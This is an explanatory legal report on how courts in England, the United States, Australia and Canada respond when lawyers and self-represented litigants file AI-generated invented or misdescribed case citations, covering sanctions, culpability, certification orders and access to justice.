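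In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), a taxpayer's AI-assisted argument cited real cases that did not support it. The tribunal suggested ways to get better answers, such as telling the AI system not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp and Johnson doubted that this would help much and insisted on checking against an authoritative source.

The Upper Tribunal addressed the lay user's duty in *The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Marc Gunnarsson* (Jones and Tilakapala, 2025). It heard HMRC's appeal against a web developer who had claimed £12,918 in coronavirus support for the self-employed, although he was working through his own company. The day before the hearing, Mr Gunnarsson filed a skeleton argument, a written outline of his case, which cited three tribunal decisions that appeared to help him. HMRC searched public and internal databases and found that none of them existed. He removed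 the citations the same day, and at the hearing he accepted that he had used AI. He lost because the scheme did not cover people who traded through a company.

Jones and Tilakapala held that unrepresented parties, "just as legal representatives, remain responsible for the accuracy" of what they present. But they did not consider Mr Gunnarsson highly culpable. He had no legal training and did not owe a regulated lawyer's duties. He may not have understood that the material was fictitious rather than merely unreliable. He was also short of time and doing his best to help the tribunal.

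Lack of time is a much weaker reason than not knowing that a chatbot can produce fictitious material. Lawyers are short of time too, and Sharp and Johnson made little allowance for the law centre being overstretched. But a person can expect a chatbot to make mistakes without suspecting that it invents cases.

### Accountants who stood by their summaries

In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (Allatt, 2026), a taxpayer with professional help contested about £211,000 in tax. His chartered accountants had missed a series of deadlines, so HMRC asked the First-tier Tribunal to strike out his appeal. The accountants prepared a skeleton argument in his name, with summaries of five cases that they said showed striking out was a last resort.

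All five cases exist, so looking up their names would not have revealed the problem. Judge Allatt examined three of them, reading two in full, and found that none was about striking out. One concerned late evidence in a VAT fraud case, and another a late application for costs. The third, *Hok*, concerned penalties for filing payroll returns late, but the accountants' summary described an HMRC application to strike out the appeal. A reader without legal training could have noticed this mismatch, because keywords on the decision's first page give its subject.

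The accountants at first would neither confirm nor deny using AI. After seeing the judge's draft decision, they admitted using it but defended the summaries as accurate. They withdrew two of the three summaries only in December 2025, and blamed an editing mistake made under time pressure. The judge did not find this explanation fully coherent, and held that the lack of care amounted to "professional incompetence on the part of any regulated individual or firm involved".

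Accountants are expert users on tax, but case law on tribunal procedure is arguably outside their training. The judge still held them to a professional standard because they were regulated and had taken on presenting a client's case. This resembles *Wilsher*, where the standard depended on the post, not the doctor's own experience. The professional standard makes sense here because Mr Elden had left everything, including writing the argument, to his accountants.

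The tribunal let Mr Elden's appeal continue, but it required the next skeleton argument to come with a full copy of every case cited, direct quotations with paragraph numbers, and a short explanation of why each case was relevant. Everyone who contributed would also have to sign a statement of what they had personally checked. Mr Elden could write the document himself, with or without AI. The accountants' failure therefore left their client with more checking to do or to pay for.

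### A warning that changes the next case

Bailey (2026), in *Omar Rafique v The Commissioners for HMRC*, considered a taxpayer's dispute over penalties connected with VAT. In February 2025 Mr Rafique sent HMRC an email full of legal argument, with a blank where his agent's name should have been. Most of its citations were wrong, and none of the cases supported him. The judge concluded that an AI system had written the email and that Mr Rafique had not reviewed it. In May 2025 another judge pointed out the incorrect references and ordered him to give the correct names and citations for any case he relied on. In July he sent two more emails with the same kinds of error, one of which still contained a prompt to insert a date.

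He lost for a different reason. The tribunal had struck out his appeal because he never supplied the HMRC decisions he wanted to challenge, and Judge Bailey refused to revive it.

Judge Bailey sympathised with litigants who hope that AI will make the contest more equal, and said that anyone may use it. But all parties, "whether legally trained or not", must make sure that what they submit is true. He did not refer Mr Rafique for contempt, because there was no evidence that Mr Rafique had known AI could invent cases or that he should check them, although the earlier judge's comments should have made him think. Judge Bailey then told him that he now knew both things, and that citing fabricated cases as genuine is contempt of court.

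That last statement is too broad if taken literally, since under *Ayinde* an honest belief that a case is real is a defence to contempt. But the warning makes it harder for Mr Rafique to claim such a belief. If he again copies out cases he has never looked up, a judge will be much less likely to accept that he thought they were genuine, even though he will have no more legal training than before. His culpability therefore depends on whether he knows about the danger, which a lay user can learn about from a single paragraph.

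The paragraph can't teach him to do everything Judge Bailey asked, however, because he must also check that each case supports his argument.

### The Olsens' near miss

Mr and Mrs Olsen, a retirement-age couple, came much closer to contempt proceedings in *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S* (2025), where they were resisting the enforcement in England of a Danish judgment for about €5.8 million. During the hearing they relied on a two-page summary of a Court of Appeal decision called *Flynn v Breitenbach*, which does not exist. They said it came from a German lawyer who was advising them informally, and at first they insisted it was on a free public database. Mr Justice Kerr thought from the summary's style that its author was a lawyer writing in a second language, so this may not have been an AI error.

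He decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to summon them for contempt, mainly because no judge was likely to be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that they had known the summary was fake. He also considered their age, their otherwise good behaviour, the public cost of proceedings, and the fact that they had gained nothing from the summary.

A court can accept that lay litigants cited a fake case innocently and still leave them to bear a loss. The Olsens had won in substance, because the judge held that the debt was now too old to enforce, and the loser usually pays the winner's costs. But Kerr (2025), in *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S (Consequential Matters)*, refused them the costs of the appeal, partly because their documents were long and repetitive and partly because they had cited the fake case, *Flynn*. He made some allowance for their lack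 of legal training when he discussed the documents, but none for the fake case, which he called "bad misconduct" even on the assumption that they had not known it was fake.

### How far the rules bend

The creditor's barrister in *Olsen* relied on *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), the leading case on how strictly court rules apply to self-represented litigants. Mr Barton was suing his former solicitors and emailed his claim form to their lawyers just before it expired. The rules allowed service by email only if those lawyers had already agreed to it, and they had not. The Supreme Court refused, by three votes to two, to treat the email as valid service, and by then he was too late to bring a new claim.

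Lord Sumption, for the majority, accepted that judges can make allowances for self-represented litigants when managing cases and conducting hearings. But he would not usually hold them to a lower standard of compliance with the rules, because leniency towards one side disadvantages the other. He allowed for an exception where a rule is particularly hard to find or understand.

*Barton* supports the equal duty in *Gunnarsson*, because HMRC has to search for an invented case whoever cites it. But Mr Barton could have learned about service by email from the court rules, whereas Mr Gunnarsson could not have learned from the Upper Tribunal's rules that an AI system can invent a decision. Leniency about Mr Gunnarsson's first mistake is therefore consistent with *Barton*, as long as it affects only the penalty and he keeps no advantage from the invented case.

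### The judges' guidance and the Civil Justice Council

In the April 2025 version of its guidance for judges on AI, quoted by Jones and Tilakapala, the judiciary acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants get, and that litigants "rarely have the skills independently to verify" the legal information it provides. Under the guidance, a judge who suspects that a litigant has used a chatbot should ask what checks the litigant made and explain that litigants are responsible for what they put to the court.

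Together, these passages seem to make people responsible for work they cannot do. The conflict is smaller when they only have to check whether a case exists. Mrs Harber could have looked up her nine decisions if someone had told her about the websites. Mr Zzaman would have found all his cases by searching, but he might still have misunderstood them. It would be fair to hold lay users strictly to checking that a case exists and to be more forgiving when they misread a real decision. Neither *Gunnarsson* nor *Rafique* makes that distinction, and Judge Bailey's warning expressly covers both checking that cases exist and understanding them.

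The guidance also has judges raise the subject of AI only once a document looks as if AI wrote it, by which time the other side may already have spent time searching for the cases it cites. In *Gunnarsson*, the tribunal emailed the taxpayer four days before he filed his skeleton argument to explain in ordinary language what it should contain. A sentence in that email about invented cases, with a link to the National Archives, might have saved HMRC the search.

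In 2025, the Civil Justice Council, a statutory body that advises on the civil courts, set up a working group to decide whether court documents prepared with AI need new rules. The terms of reference, published in *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, confine the question to legal representatives. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), the working group names better access to justice as one of its aims. The council had not listed a final report as of 17 November 2026.

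Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) describes a strong consensus among consultation respondents that lawyers' drafting needs no extra rules because their professional obligations already cover it. This argument is reasonable for solicitors, but it cannot justify leaving things as they are for Mr Rafique, who has no such obligations.

### Who paid for the checking

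In each of these cases, someone other than the person who filed the material ended up checking it.

| Case | Who filed the material | What was wrong | Who checked it | Consequence for those who filed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* | Trainee barrister and law centre | Five invented cases | The council's lawyers | £2,000 each, and referral to regulators |
| *Al-Haroun* | Solicitor and client | 18 of 45 citations invented | A judicial assistant | Referral of the solicitor to his regulator |
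| *Harber* | Taxpayer | Nine invented cases | The tribunal | None reported |
| *Gunnarsson* | Taxpayer | Three invented cases | HMRC | A warning |
| *Elden* | Accountants, in the taxpayer's name | At least three real cases wrongly summarised | HMRC and the judge | A finding of incompetence, and stricter directions for the client |
| *Rafique* | Taxpayer | Wrong references and irrelevant cases | Two judges | A warning |
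| *Olsen* | Couple without a lawyer | One invented case | The judge | Loss of their appeal costs |

*Ayinde* was the only one of these cases in which the court ordered compensation for the other side. Law360 Canada's *Use of fake cases by U.K. lawyer qualifies as professional misconduct* reports that the judge also significantly reduced the costs Mr Ayinde recovered for his successful claim. Because he had legal aid, that loss probably fell on his lawyers or on public funds.

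Putting the duty to look up a case on the person who cites it is efficient, even if that person is a lay user, because she can usually check it with less work than her opponent. If the case is real, either side can stop searching once they find it. If she can't find it, she can delete it from her draft, but her opponent has to keep searching until he is confident that it does not exist. That is why Haringey's solicitor brought in a barrister and HMRC searched its internal records as well as the public ones.

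The case for lighter penalties is harder to test because the people in the table also behaved differently once someone caught the error. Mr Gunnarsson withdrew his cases within a day, while Mr Ayinde's lawyers and Mr Elden's accountants argued. Sharp and Johnson treat a prompt and truthful explanation as a reason for leniency whoever gives it. But they still referred the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* to his regulator even though he admitted everything and reported himself, so training seems to matter separately from candour. Training can also count against people who represent themselves. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), a solicitor who had lost his licence cited 25 non-existent cases in his own appeal. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal, giving his former profession as one reason.

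Unequal penalties are defensible on this basis. Punishing someone for ignoring a danger he had never heard of achieves little more than a warning would. English lawyers, by contrast, have had professional guidance on invented cases since 2023. But each new litigant can make the mistake once before anyone warns him, and each time an opponent or a court has to find it. HMRC has databases, lawyers and a public budget to help it find such errors. A tenant whose landlord sends her an invented case may have none of these and may give up a good claim. Jones and Tilakapala recognised that an opponent or a tribunal will sometimes miss the error.

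Low culpability also doesn't settle who should bear the cost. The learner driver in *Nettleship* had to pay without being morally at fault. In the tax cases, a finding that the taxpayer was not much to blame has in practice left the cost with HMRC and the tribunal, partly because the First-tier Tribunal's tax chamber can order one side to pay the other's costs only in limited circumstances, such as unreasonable conduct. *Olsen* shows that a court can decline to punish people and still make them bear some of the expense. But even a small costs order could deter litigants with little money from bringing a good case.

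The companies that built the AI tools bore none of the cost, although an automatic check against court records could have caught Mr Gunnarsson's three citations before he saw them.

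## American court sanctions for lawyers and self-represented litigants

Most of the known rulings on invented citations are American. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted the entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and found that 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions worldwide were American. American judges apply much the same duty as English ones, but have been more willing to make people pay for breaching it, including people without lawyers.

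### Rule 11 and its two steps

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers civil cases in the federal trial courts, requires a lawyer to sign every filing. A party without a lawyer must sign her own. By signing, she vouches that she made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" beforehand and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A judge who cannot find a cited case will often issue an order to show cause, which requires the signer to explain why she should not be sanctioned (penalized for misconduct in the lawsuit).

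The judge first decides whether the signer broke the rule. The test is objective, so an honest belief that a cited case was real is no defence if a reasonable inquiry would have shown otherwise. The judge then chooses a sanction, which may be no heavier than needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position.

Expertise could matter at either step. The Supreme Court has said that the legal inquiry expected of a party "may vary from case to case", so a judge could require less research from a tenant than from her landlord's lawyer. For the second step, the official notes to the 1993 version of the rule list factors a judge may consider, including whether the person is trained in the law, the person's finances and any similar past conduct.

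Rule 11 also bars judges from fining a represented client for a baseless legal argument, because the lawyer is responsible for it. A self-represented litigant signs her own filings, so she does not have this protection.

A federal case from Oklahoma illustrates the two steps. Berman's *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* describes *Brownfield v. Cherokee County School District* (2026), in which a man suing a school district cited eight cases that either did not exist or did not support him as he claimed. He admitted that he had not checked them, which was enough to establish a breach. But he had paid $1,800 for a two-month course on AI and promised not to use AI in that court again. The judge gave him credit for this and for having no lawyer, and set the sanction at $500, roughly the cost of two hours of the opposing lawyer's time.

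### Why lenient reading does not cover invented cases

American courts do give self-represented litigants leeway in how they write their complaints. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an Illinois prisoner without a lawyer sued over injuries he said he had suffered in solitary confinement. The lower courts dismissed his complaint, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding such complaints to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers".

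This leniency lets a judge look past poor drafting to the facts a person alleges. If a tenant writes that her landlord kept the deposit for no reason but names the wrong statute, the judge can identify the right one. If she cites an invented case, the judge has no real case to interpret generously, and the landlord's lawyer still has to search for it. The judge can ignore the false citation and read the rest of her complaint leniently, but that doesn't change whether she made a reasonable inquiry before signing. The judge in *Brownfield* read the plaintiff's papers liberally and still found a breach.

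### Lawyers who cited invented cases

American courts began to deal seriously with AI-invented citations after the Southern District of New York ruled in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. The lawyers had stood by court decisions invented by ChatGPT even after the judge questioned whether the decisions existed. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Penalties have since grown. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) concerned two Tennessee lawyers whose appeals arose from a dispute about a city fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in the lawyers' briefs. The court searched for one nonexistent decision in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and in its own archive, then looked at three decisions with similar names. It ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the cases they had cited and explain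 how they had checked them. They refused, called the order void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassment.

Rule 11 does not cover appeals, so the court used the federal rule on frivolous appeals and its inherent power to punish bad faith. It fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the fees were more than $30,000. Judge Bush explained that smaller fines had plainly not worked. He listed four aggravating factors: the lawyers were already appealing against sanctions for other misconduct, both had a record of dishonesty towards courts, they had defied the order to explain themselves, and they had attacked the judges instead of apologising. The court did not sanction their client because it had no evidence that he had taken part.

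Sanctions can affect clients too. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that UIC Law Library also describes, the judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The financial penalties totaled about $110,000, the most that Vaquill found for any American case involving a lawyer.

In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi found invented citations in both sides' briefs in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*, two out-of-state lawyers admitted using AI without checking the results. The judge ordered one to pay $3,500 and the other $2,500, and barred both from appearing in that district for two years. Two local lawyers, who didn't know their colleagues had used AI, paid $1,000 each for signing the briefs without reviewing them. The judge removed all four from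 the case. Since all four were qualified lawyers, the local lawyers' smaller payments reflect their smaller part in the mistake.

### Self-represented litigants who cited invented cases

In *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), a father represented himself in a child support appeal before the California Court of Appeal. His brief cited at least two cases that did not exist and attributed invented quotations to real ones. He admitted that he had used an AI tool and had not verified the citations. The court held him "to the same standard as an attorney" and disregarded his whole brief, but did not fine him, because he had admitted the error and a fine would not have been in his children's interests. His salary was nearly $20,000 a month, which shows that some litigants without a lawyer can afford one.

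*Sheerer* also extended to self-represented litigants an earlier warning to California lawyers that they must personally read and verify every citation they file. Reading and verifying a citation is much harder for a lay user than looking up a case name.

Other California panels have differed on whether to sanction self-represented litigants. *No AI sanctions here* (2025), a post on a California appeals blog, quotes a ruling in which the panel spared a self-represented litigant but warned that future ones "may not be so fortunate". In August 2026, another panel ordered a husband and wife to pay their opponent's legal fees on appeal in *Varma v. The Bank of New York Mellon*. California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that the panel left the trial court to set the amount. The couple had apologised, but according to the legal blog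 post *Appeal Sanctions*, contradictory statements had damaged their credibility.

In August 2025, a federal judge in Michigan warned Paul Kimmel, who was representing himself, about his citations. Within three months she found dozens more false or misleading ones in his papers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* excerpts her decision in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*. Kimmel blamed editing mistakes and unreliable secondary sources, but she did not believe him. She accepted that he lacked a lawyer's experience and resources, and that what counts as a reasonable inquiry can vary from case to case. But she concluded that, with so many false citations, he could not have made a reasonable inquiry by any standard. She fined him $100 for each of 29 false citations, $2,900 in all, and said the rate would double each time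 she had to deal with the problem again. She would not have punished formatting mistakes or an occasional misquotation.

Some courts have acknowledged that self-represented litigants have worse research tools than lawyers. In *Wilcox v. Gingrinch* (2026), a couple appealing in a dispute with their contractor relied on 14 fabricated cases. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* reports that the Indiana Court of Appeals recognised that self-represented litigants usually lack Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases. The court did not fine the couple, but it held them to the same standard as lawyers and treated their arguments as abandoned, so they lost the appeal.

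Unequal access to legal databases is a weak excuse for citing an invented case, because free databases such as CourtListener cover most published decisions. It is a better excuse for relying on a real case that a later court has overruled, since the commercial services flag such changes. Automated checking may eventually reduce this disadvantage. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. A system built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, reliably caught invented cases but only about half of the wrong page references. Limited access to legal databases also reduced the systems' performance.

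Furuya (2026), in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, gives the fullest account of how an American court treats lack of training. Jeffrey Kotchka was challenging a ruling on his mother's will in the Arizona Court of Appeals. Six of the eight citations in his brief were wrong, and two of the cases did not exist. He admitted he had done nothing to verify them. The court noted that he had not used the public law libraries or the free guides on its website.

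Judge Furuya held that everyone who files a document is responsible for its accuracy. A lack of legal training does not excuse a false citation, she held, but it can affect the choice of sanction. The court ordered Mr Kotchka to pay the part of his sister's legal fees that the false citations had caused. It also rejected his appeal because he had no valid authority left. The judge thanked Mr Kotchka for his candour, but he had kept pressing the appeal after his sister's lawyers pointed out the errors and after the hearing about them.

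### What the counts show

These rulings made news or set precedents, so they may not be typical. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in New York state courts in the year to February 2026 in which judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. In the six that involved self-represented litigants, judges imposed no large fines on them. By contrast, Loudon (2026) reports that a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500 for a single brief. Thirteen cases are too few to measure the difference precisely.

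Charlotin's database is much larger. By Vaquill's count, self-represented litigants account for 59% of its American entries and lawyers for 39%. The payment figures come from different dates.

| American entries in the database | Lawyers | Self-represented litigants |
|---|---|---|
| Number by 12 October 2026 | 587 | 885 |
| Entries with a payment above $1 | 158 by October 2026 | At least 24 by March 2026 |
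| Median payment | $3,000 | No figure |
| Largest payment | About $110,000 | Over $66,000 by March 2026 |

About 27% of the lawyers' entries include a payment. Strom (2026) reports 24 fines for self-represented litigants in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The Indiana Lawyer found 294 cases involving these litigants in the database for 2025 alone, which would put the share fined at about 8%, and probably lower once cases from other years are included. The gap may have narrowed, because more than half of the 24 fines had come since December 2025.

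The individual entries fit this pattern. In 32 consecutive American entries for self-represented litigants from March and April 2026, Charlotin lists only a warning or admonishment for 16 and no outcome for another eight. Two involve an order or recommendation to pay costs. But in four the litigant's case ended, though it is not always clear from the short entries whether the false citations were the reason. Losing a good claim could cost a litigant far more than a typical fine.

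Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, sees a growing crackdown in the same data. Her figures, which cover all parties, don't clearly support this. Courts imposed financial sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 (19%), but in 58 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (9%). Some of the later cases were probably still awaiting a decision on sanctions, so the rate may not have really fallen.

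The database covers only decisions in which a judge discussed the problem, so it omits fake cases that judges ignored without comment. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files, so the 59% share does not show that self-represented litigants make more mistakes per document. The payments combine fines and legal fees, and the amounts are not always reliable. For *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, an Alabama case, the database gives about $35,600, while UIC Law Library reports fees of more than $47,000. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented litigants who had to pay were also vexatious, meaning they brought repeated or abusive lawsuits, so judges may have been punishing that as much as the fake cases.

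A trained lawyer may still lack the time or staff to check AI output. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Since most American lawyers in private practice work in small firms, this does not prove that small firms make more mistakes. But a lawyer who works alone may know how to check citations and still have no colleague to catch an error she misses.

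### Training, warnings, candour and repetition

Legal training is the best available predictor of whether someone must pay a sanction, but a comparison of the cases shows that it is much less useful for predicting the amount.

| Case | Who filed the false citations | Earlier warning or discipline | Response when caught | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whiting* | Two lawyers | Discipline for dishonesty | Defied the court | $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs |
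| *Withers* | Four lawyers | None reported | Admitted fault | $1,000 to $3,500 each, and removal |
| *Sheerer* | Father without a lawyer | None reported | Admitted fault | Brief disregarded |
| *Wilcox* | Couple without a lawyer | None reported | Not reported | Arguments treated as abandoned |
| *Brownfield* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | None reported | Admitted fault, took a course | $500 |
| *Kotchka* | Son without a lawyer | Opponent had pointed out the errors | Admitted fault, kept his appeal going | Part of his sister's fees |
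| *Varma* | Couple without a lawyer | None reported | Apologised, contradicted themselves | Opponent's fees |
| *Lothamer* | Defendant without a lawyer | Warning from the same judge | Denied using AI | $2,900 |

The lawyers in *Withers* admitted fault and still received heavier penalties than the father in *Sheerer* or the plaintiff in *Brownfield*. Among lawyers, defiance and past misconduct help explain why the sanctions in *Whiting* cost so much more than those in *Withers*. Other appeals courts have made the same connection. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit made a lawyer pay $2,500 and said, in a ruling quoted by Vaquill, that it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each. They had defended invented material as typing errors, according to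 the law firm Steptoe.

Honesty seems to help most when the person also corrects the mistake. Mr Kotchka was honest but left his opponent fighting an appeal that no valid authority supported. In *Massetti v. Greenspring Capital Management* (2026), a Florida plaintiff without a lawyer tried to correct his citations and withdrew his case, and Charlotin reports that the judge treated both as reasons not to impose sanctions. Denial does not always lead to a penalty, though. The Seventh Circuit did not sanction a man who denied using AI after he attributed invented quotations to two cases, according to The Indiana Lawyer.

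A previous warning ought to matter a great deal, as *Rafique* suggests, but there is little evidence that it does. *Lothamer* is the only case in the table in which the judge had already warned the self-represented litigant. Mr Kimmel paid nearly six times as much as the plaintiff in *Brownfield*, but he had 29 false citations compared with the plaintiff's eight. He paid $100 per citation, and the plaintiff paid about $63. Most of the difference therefore comes from the number of false citations, though repetition would be expensive if the court doubled the rate, as threatened.

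Expertise matters least when a court orders compensation. A court can fine an untrained person less, but the opponent's lawyers bill for the same hours no matter who cited the invented case. The fee orders in *Kotchka* and *Varma* are based on that expense, so a lay litigant can end up paying much more than the typical lawyer in the database. The litigant who had to pay more than $66,000 had sued over the rights to single-letter web addresses and kept citing fake cases after apologising. His opponent's lawyers said his conduct had cost more than $210,000 and asked for that amount, but the court awarded less than a third of it.

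## Court orders to certify AI-assisted filings and the access-to-justice objection

A certification order is a court order requiring anyone who files a document to state that someone has checked the AI-assisted material in it. Judges who issue these orders want the check to happen before the filer signs, whereas fines and fee awards come after an opponent or a judge has already gone looking for an invented case.

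Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first court order on certifying AI-assisted filings in May 2023, three days after the *New York Times* reported on *Mata v. Avianca*. His order covered self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, and he would strike any filing from a party who had not filed the certificate. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) describes how other American and Canadian courts followed within weeks, each with its own wording. The main objection concerns access to justice, people's practical ability to use the courts and get legal help. Many litigants who use a chatbot have no other help, and a certification order requires them to vouch for work they may be unable to judge.

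### Florida's orders

In January 2026, Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit (Miami-Dade County) and Seventeenth Judicial Circuit (Broward County) began requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, with penalties ranging from striking the document to contempt proceedings, according to Jax Daily Record's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*.

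In Miami-Dade, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) required anyone who used a generative AI tool to prepare a filing to say so on the face of the filing. They also had to certify that every factual assertion, legal authority and citation had been "independently reviewed and verified for accuracy". The order had no exceptions, so it applied even to a tenant who used a chatbot only to tidy her grammar. If she didn't disclose that use, a judge could penalise her even if every citation was correct.

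WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026) reports that the two circuits replaced their orders with matching ones in May. The new Miami-Dade order, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), exempted grammar and spelling edits and routine research on AI legal research platforms. It also made the certificate more demanding by requiring the signer to have "read and verified the accuracy of every citation", along with any quotation, fact or legal analysis that the AI system had drafted. The order added dismissal of the whole case to the possible penalties.

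The research exemption probably helped lawyers more than tenants. A lawyer who found a case with a paid research tool and wrote the paragraph herself had nothing to disclose. A tenant who got the same case from a general chatbot would have been less sure that the exemption applied, because the order listed ChatGPT as generative AI and didn't define a legal research platform. The order's cross-references were also wrong, so a reader looking for how to disclose would have landed on a paragraph about candour.

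Under a separate paragraph, self-represented litigants "must be aware of the technology's propensity to generate fictitious legal authorities". In *Gunnarsson* and *Rafique*, ignorance of that danger was the main reason for leniency. An order on a court's website can remove this excuse even if the people who need the warning never see it.

The replacement lasted less than four weeks. On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork (*Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026). It barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements from 15 June, and instead amended the statewide rule on signatures. Everyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not AI helped produce it. Sanctions range from a reprimand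 to dismissal, and a court can impose them only after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard.

This promise is much narrower than the May certificate. It doesn't refer to AI or cover the quality of the legal analysis. But it is stricter about authorities. The signer promises that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", and that qualification doesn't apply to the promise about authorities. By contrast, a federal litigant under Rule 11 vouches only for the result of a reasonable inquiry. A Florida tenant who looks up a case, misreads the page and cites it wrongly has made a false representation however careful she was, though the judge need not punish her.

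Federal judges in Florida may continue to require certificates about AI use. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, one judge requires every party to certify either that no generative AI was used in a filing or that the filer "or another human" reviewed the AI's language. The second option helps lay users because they can ask someone more capable to do the review.

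### Australia and Canada

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* covers everyone who files documents, with or without a lawyer. They must disclose their use of AI only in the circumstances the note sets out or when the court asks. But everyone should be ready to tell the court which tool they used, how they used it and why.

The Federal Court of Australia gives lay people and lawyers separate guidance. The same note directs people without lawyers to a practice note for litigants in person, and lawyers to a page of resources on generative AI. Robbie (2026) reports in *Federal Court releases practice note for self-represented litigants* that the litigants' note came out in March 2026 with practical tools. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, had asked for it to explain how to verify AI material and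 when to disclose it, according to TheLawyerMag's *Federal Court practice note for in-person litigants should address AI, case management*. By contrast, the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia addresses both lawyers and self-represented litigants in a single text, its *Practice Direction*.

Separate guidance suits the problem well, because a lawyer should already know about invented cases and where to look a decision up.

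Several Canadian courts have required disclosure since 2023, with discouraging results. Marie-Anne Paquette, Chief Justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, says in Mach's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts* (2026) that many litigants ignore the requirement and others don't realise that the tool they used was AI. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) adds that a court has no reliable way to spot undisclosed use until something goes wrong. A judge who assumes that a filing without a disclosure involved no AI will therefore often be mistaken. The requirement also draws extra scrutiny to honest litigants rather than careless ones.

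### Certifying ten citations

Suppose the tenant's brief has ten citations from a chatbot, and she has no paid legal database. Before signing the May certificate, she would have to find each decision, check the quotation and page number, read enough to see whether it supports her argument, and find out whether a later court has overruled it. The times in this table are invented.

| Task | Tenant with free tools, minutes per citation | Lawyer with a paid database, minutes per citation |
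|---|---|---|
| Find the decision | 3 | 1 |
| Match the quotation and page number | 7 | 3 |
| Read it for what it decides | 45 | 15 |
| Look for later decisions that overrule it | 20 | 1 |
| Total for ten citations | 12 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

On these figures, the tenant spends nearly four times as long as the lawyer, and she spends most of that time reading. The gap is widest for the last task because she has no commercial service to flag overruled cases. Even after 12 hours, she may have misunderstood what she read. A public law library with a commercial database would help, if there is one near her and it is open when she isn't working.

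The first two tasks take her 1 hour 40 minutes, and they may be all that Florida's statewide rule requires, depending on how judges read "accurately cited". If the phrase means only that the name, court, date, page and quotation are right, a careful lay person can comply. If it also means that the case supports the argument, she needs close to the full 12 hours.

The certificate also covers all ten citations. If the tenant gets each one right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so she would sign a false certificate in about two briefs out of five despite being diligent. A lawyer who is right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting all ten right. A judge who treats one wrong page number as a breach will therefore find many people in breach who did check their citations.

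She could also cite fewer cases. If she can manage without eight of the ten, deleting them cuts the checking work by 80% and raises the chance of a fully accurate brief to about 90%. Using a chatbot probably leads her to cite more cases.

### How many filings AI has touched, and what happened to them

Legal help is hard to get in the United States. The country ranks 112th of 143 for the accessibility and affordability of civil justice in the World Justice Project's 2025 index, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project has asked about AI in its intake survey since April 2024. By June 2026, Mach reports, 51.4% of respondents had used AI tools to help represent themselves. The respondents had sought support, so they may not be typical.

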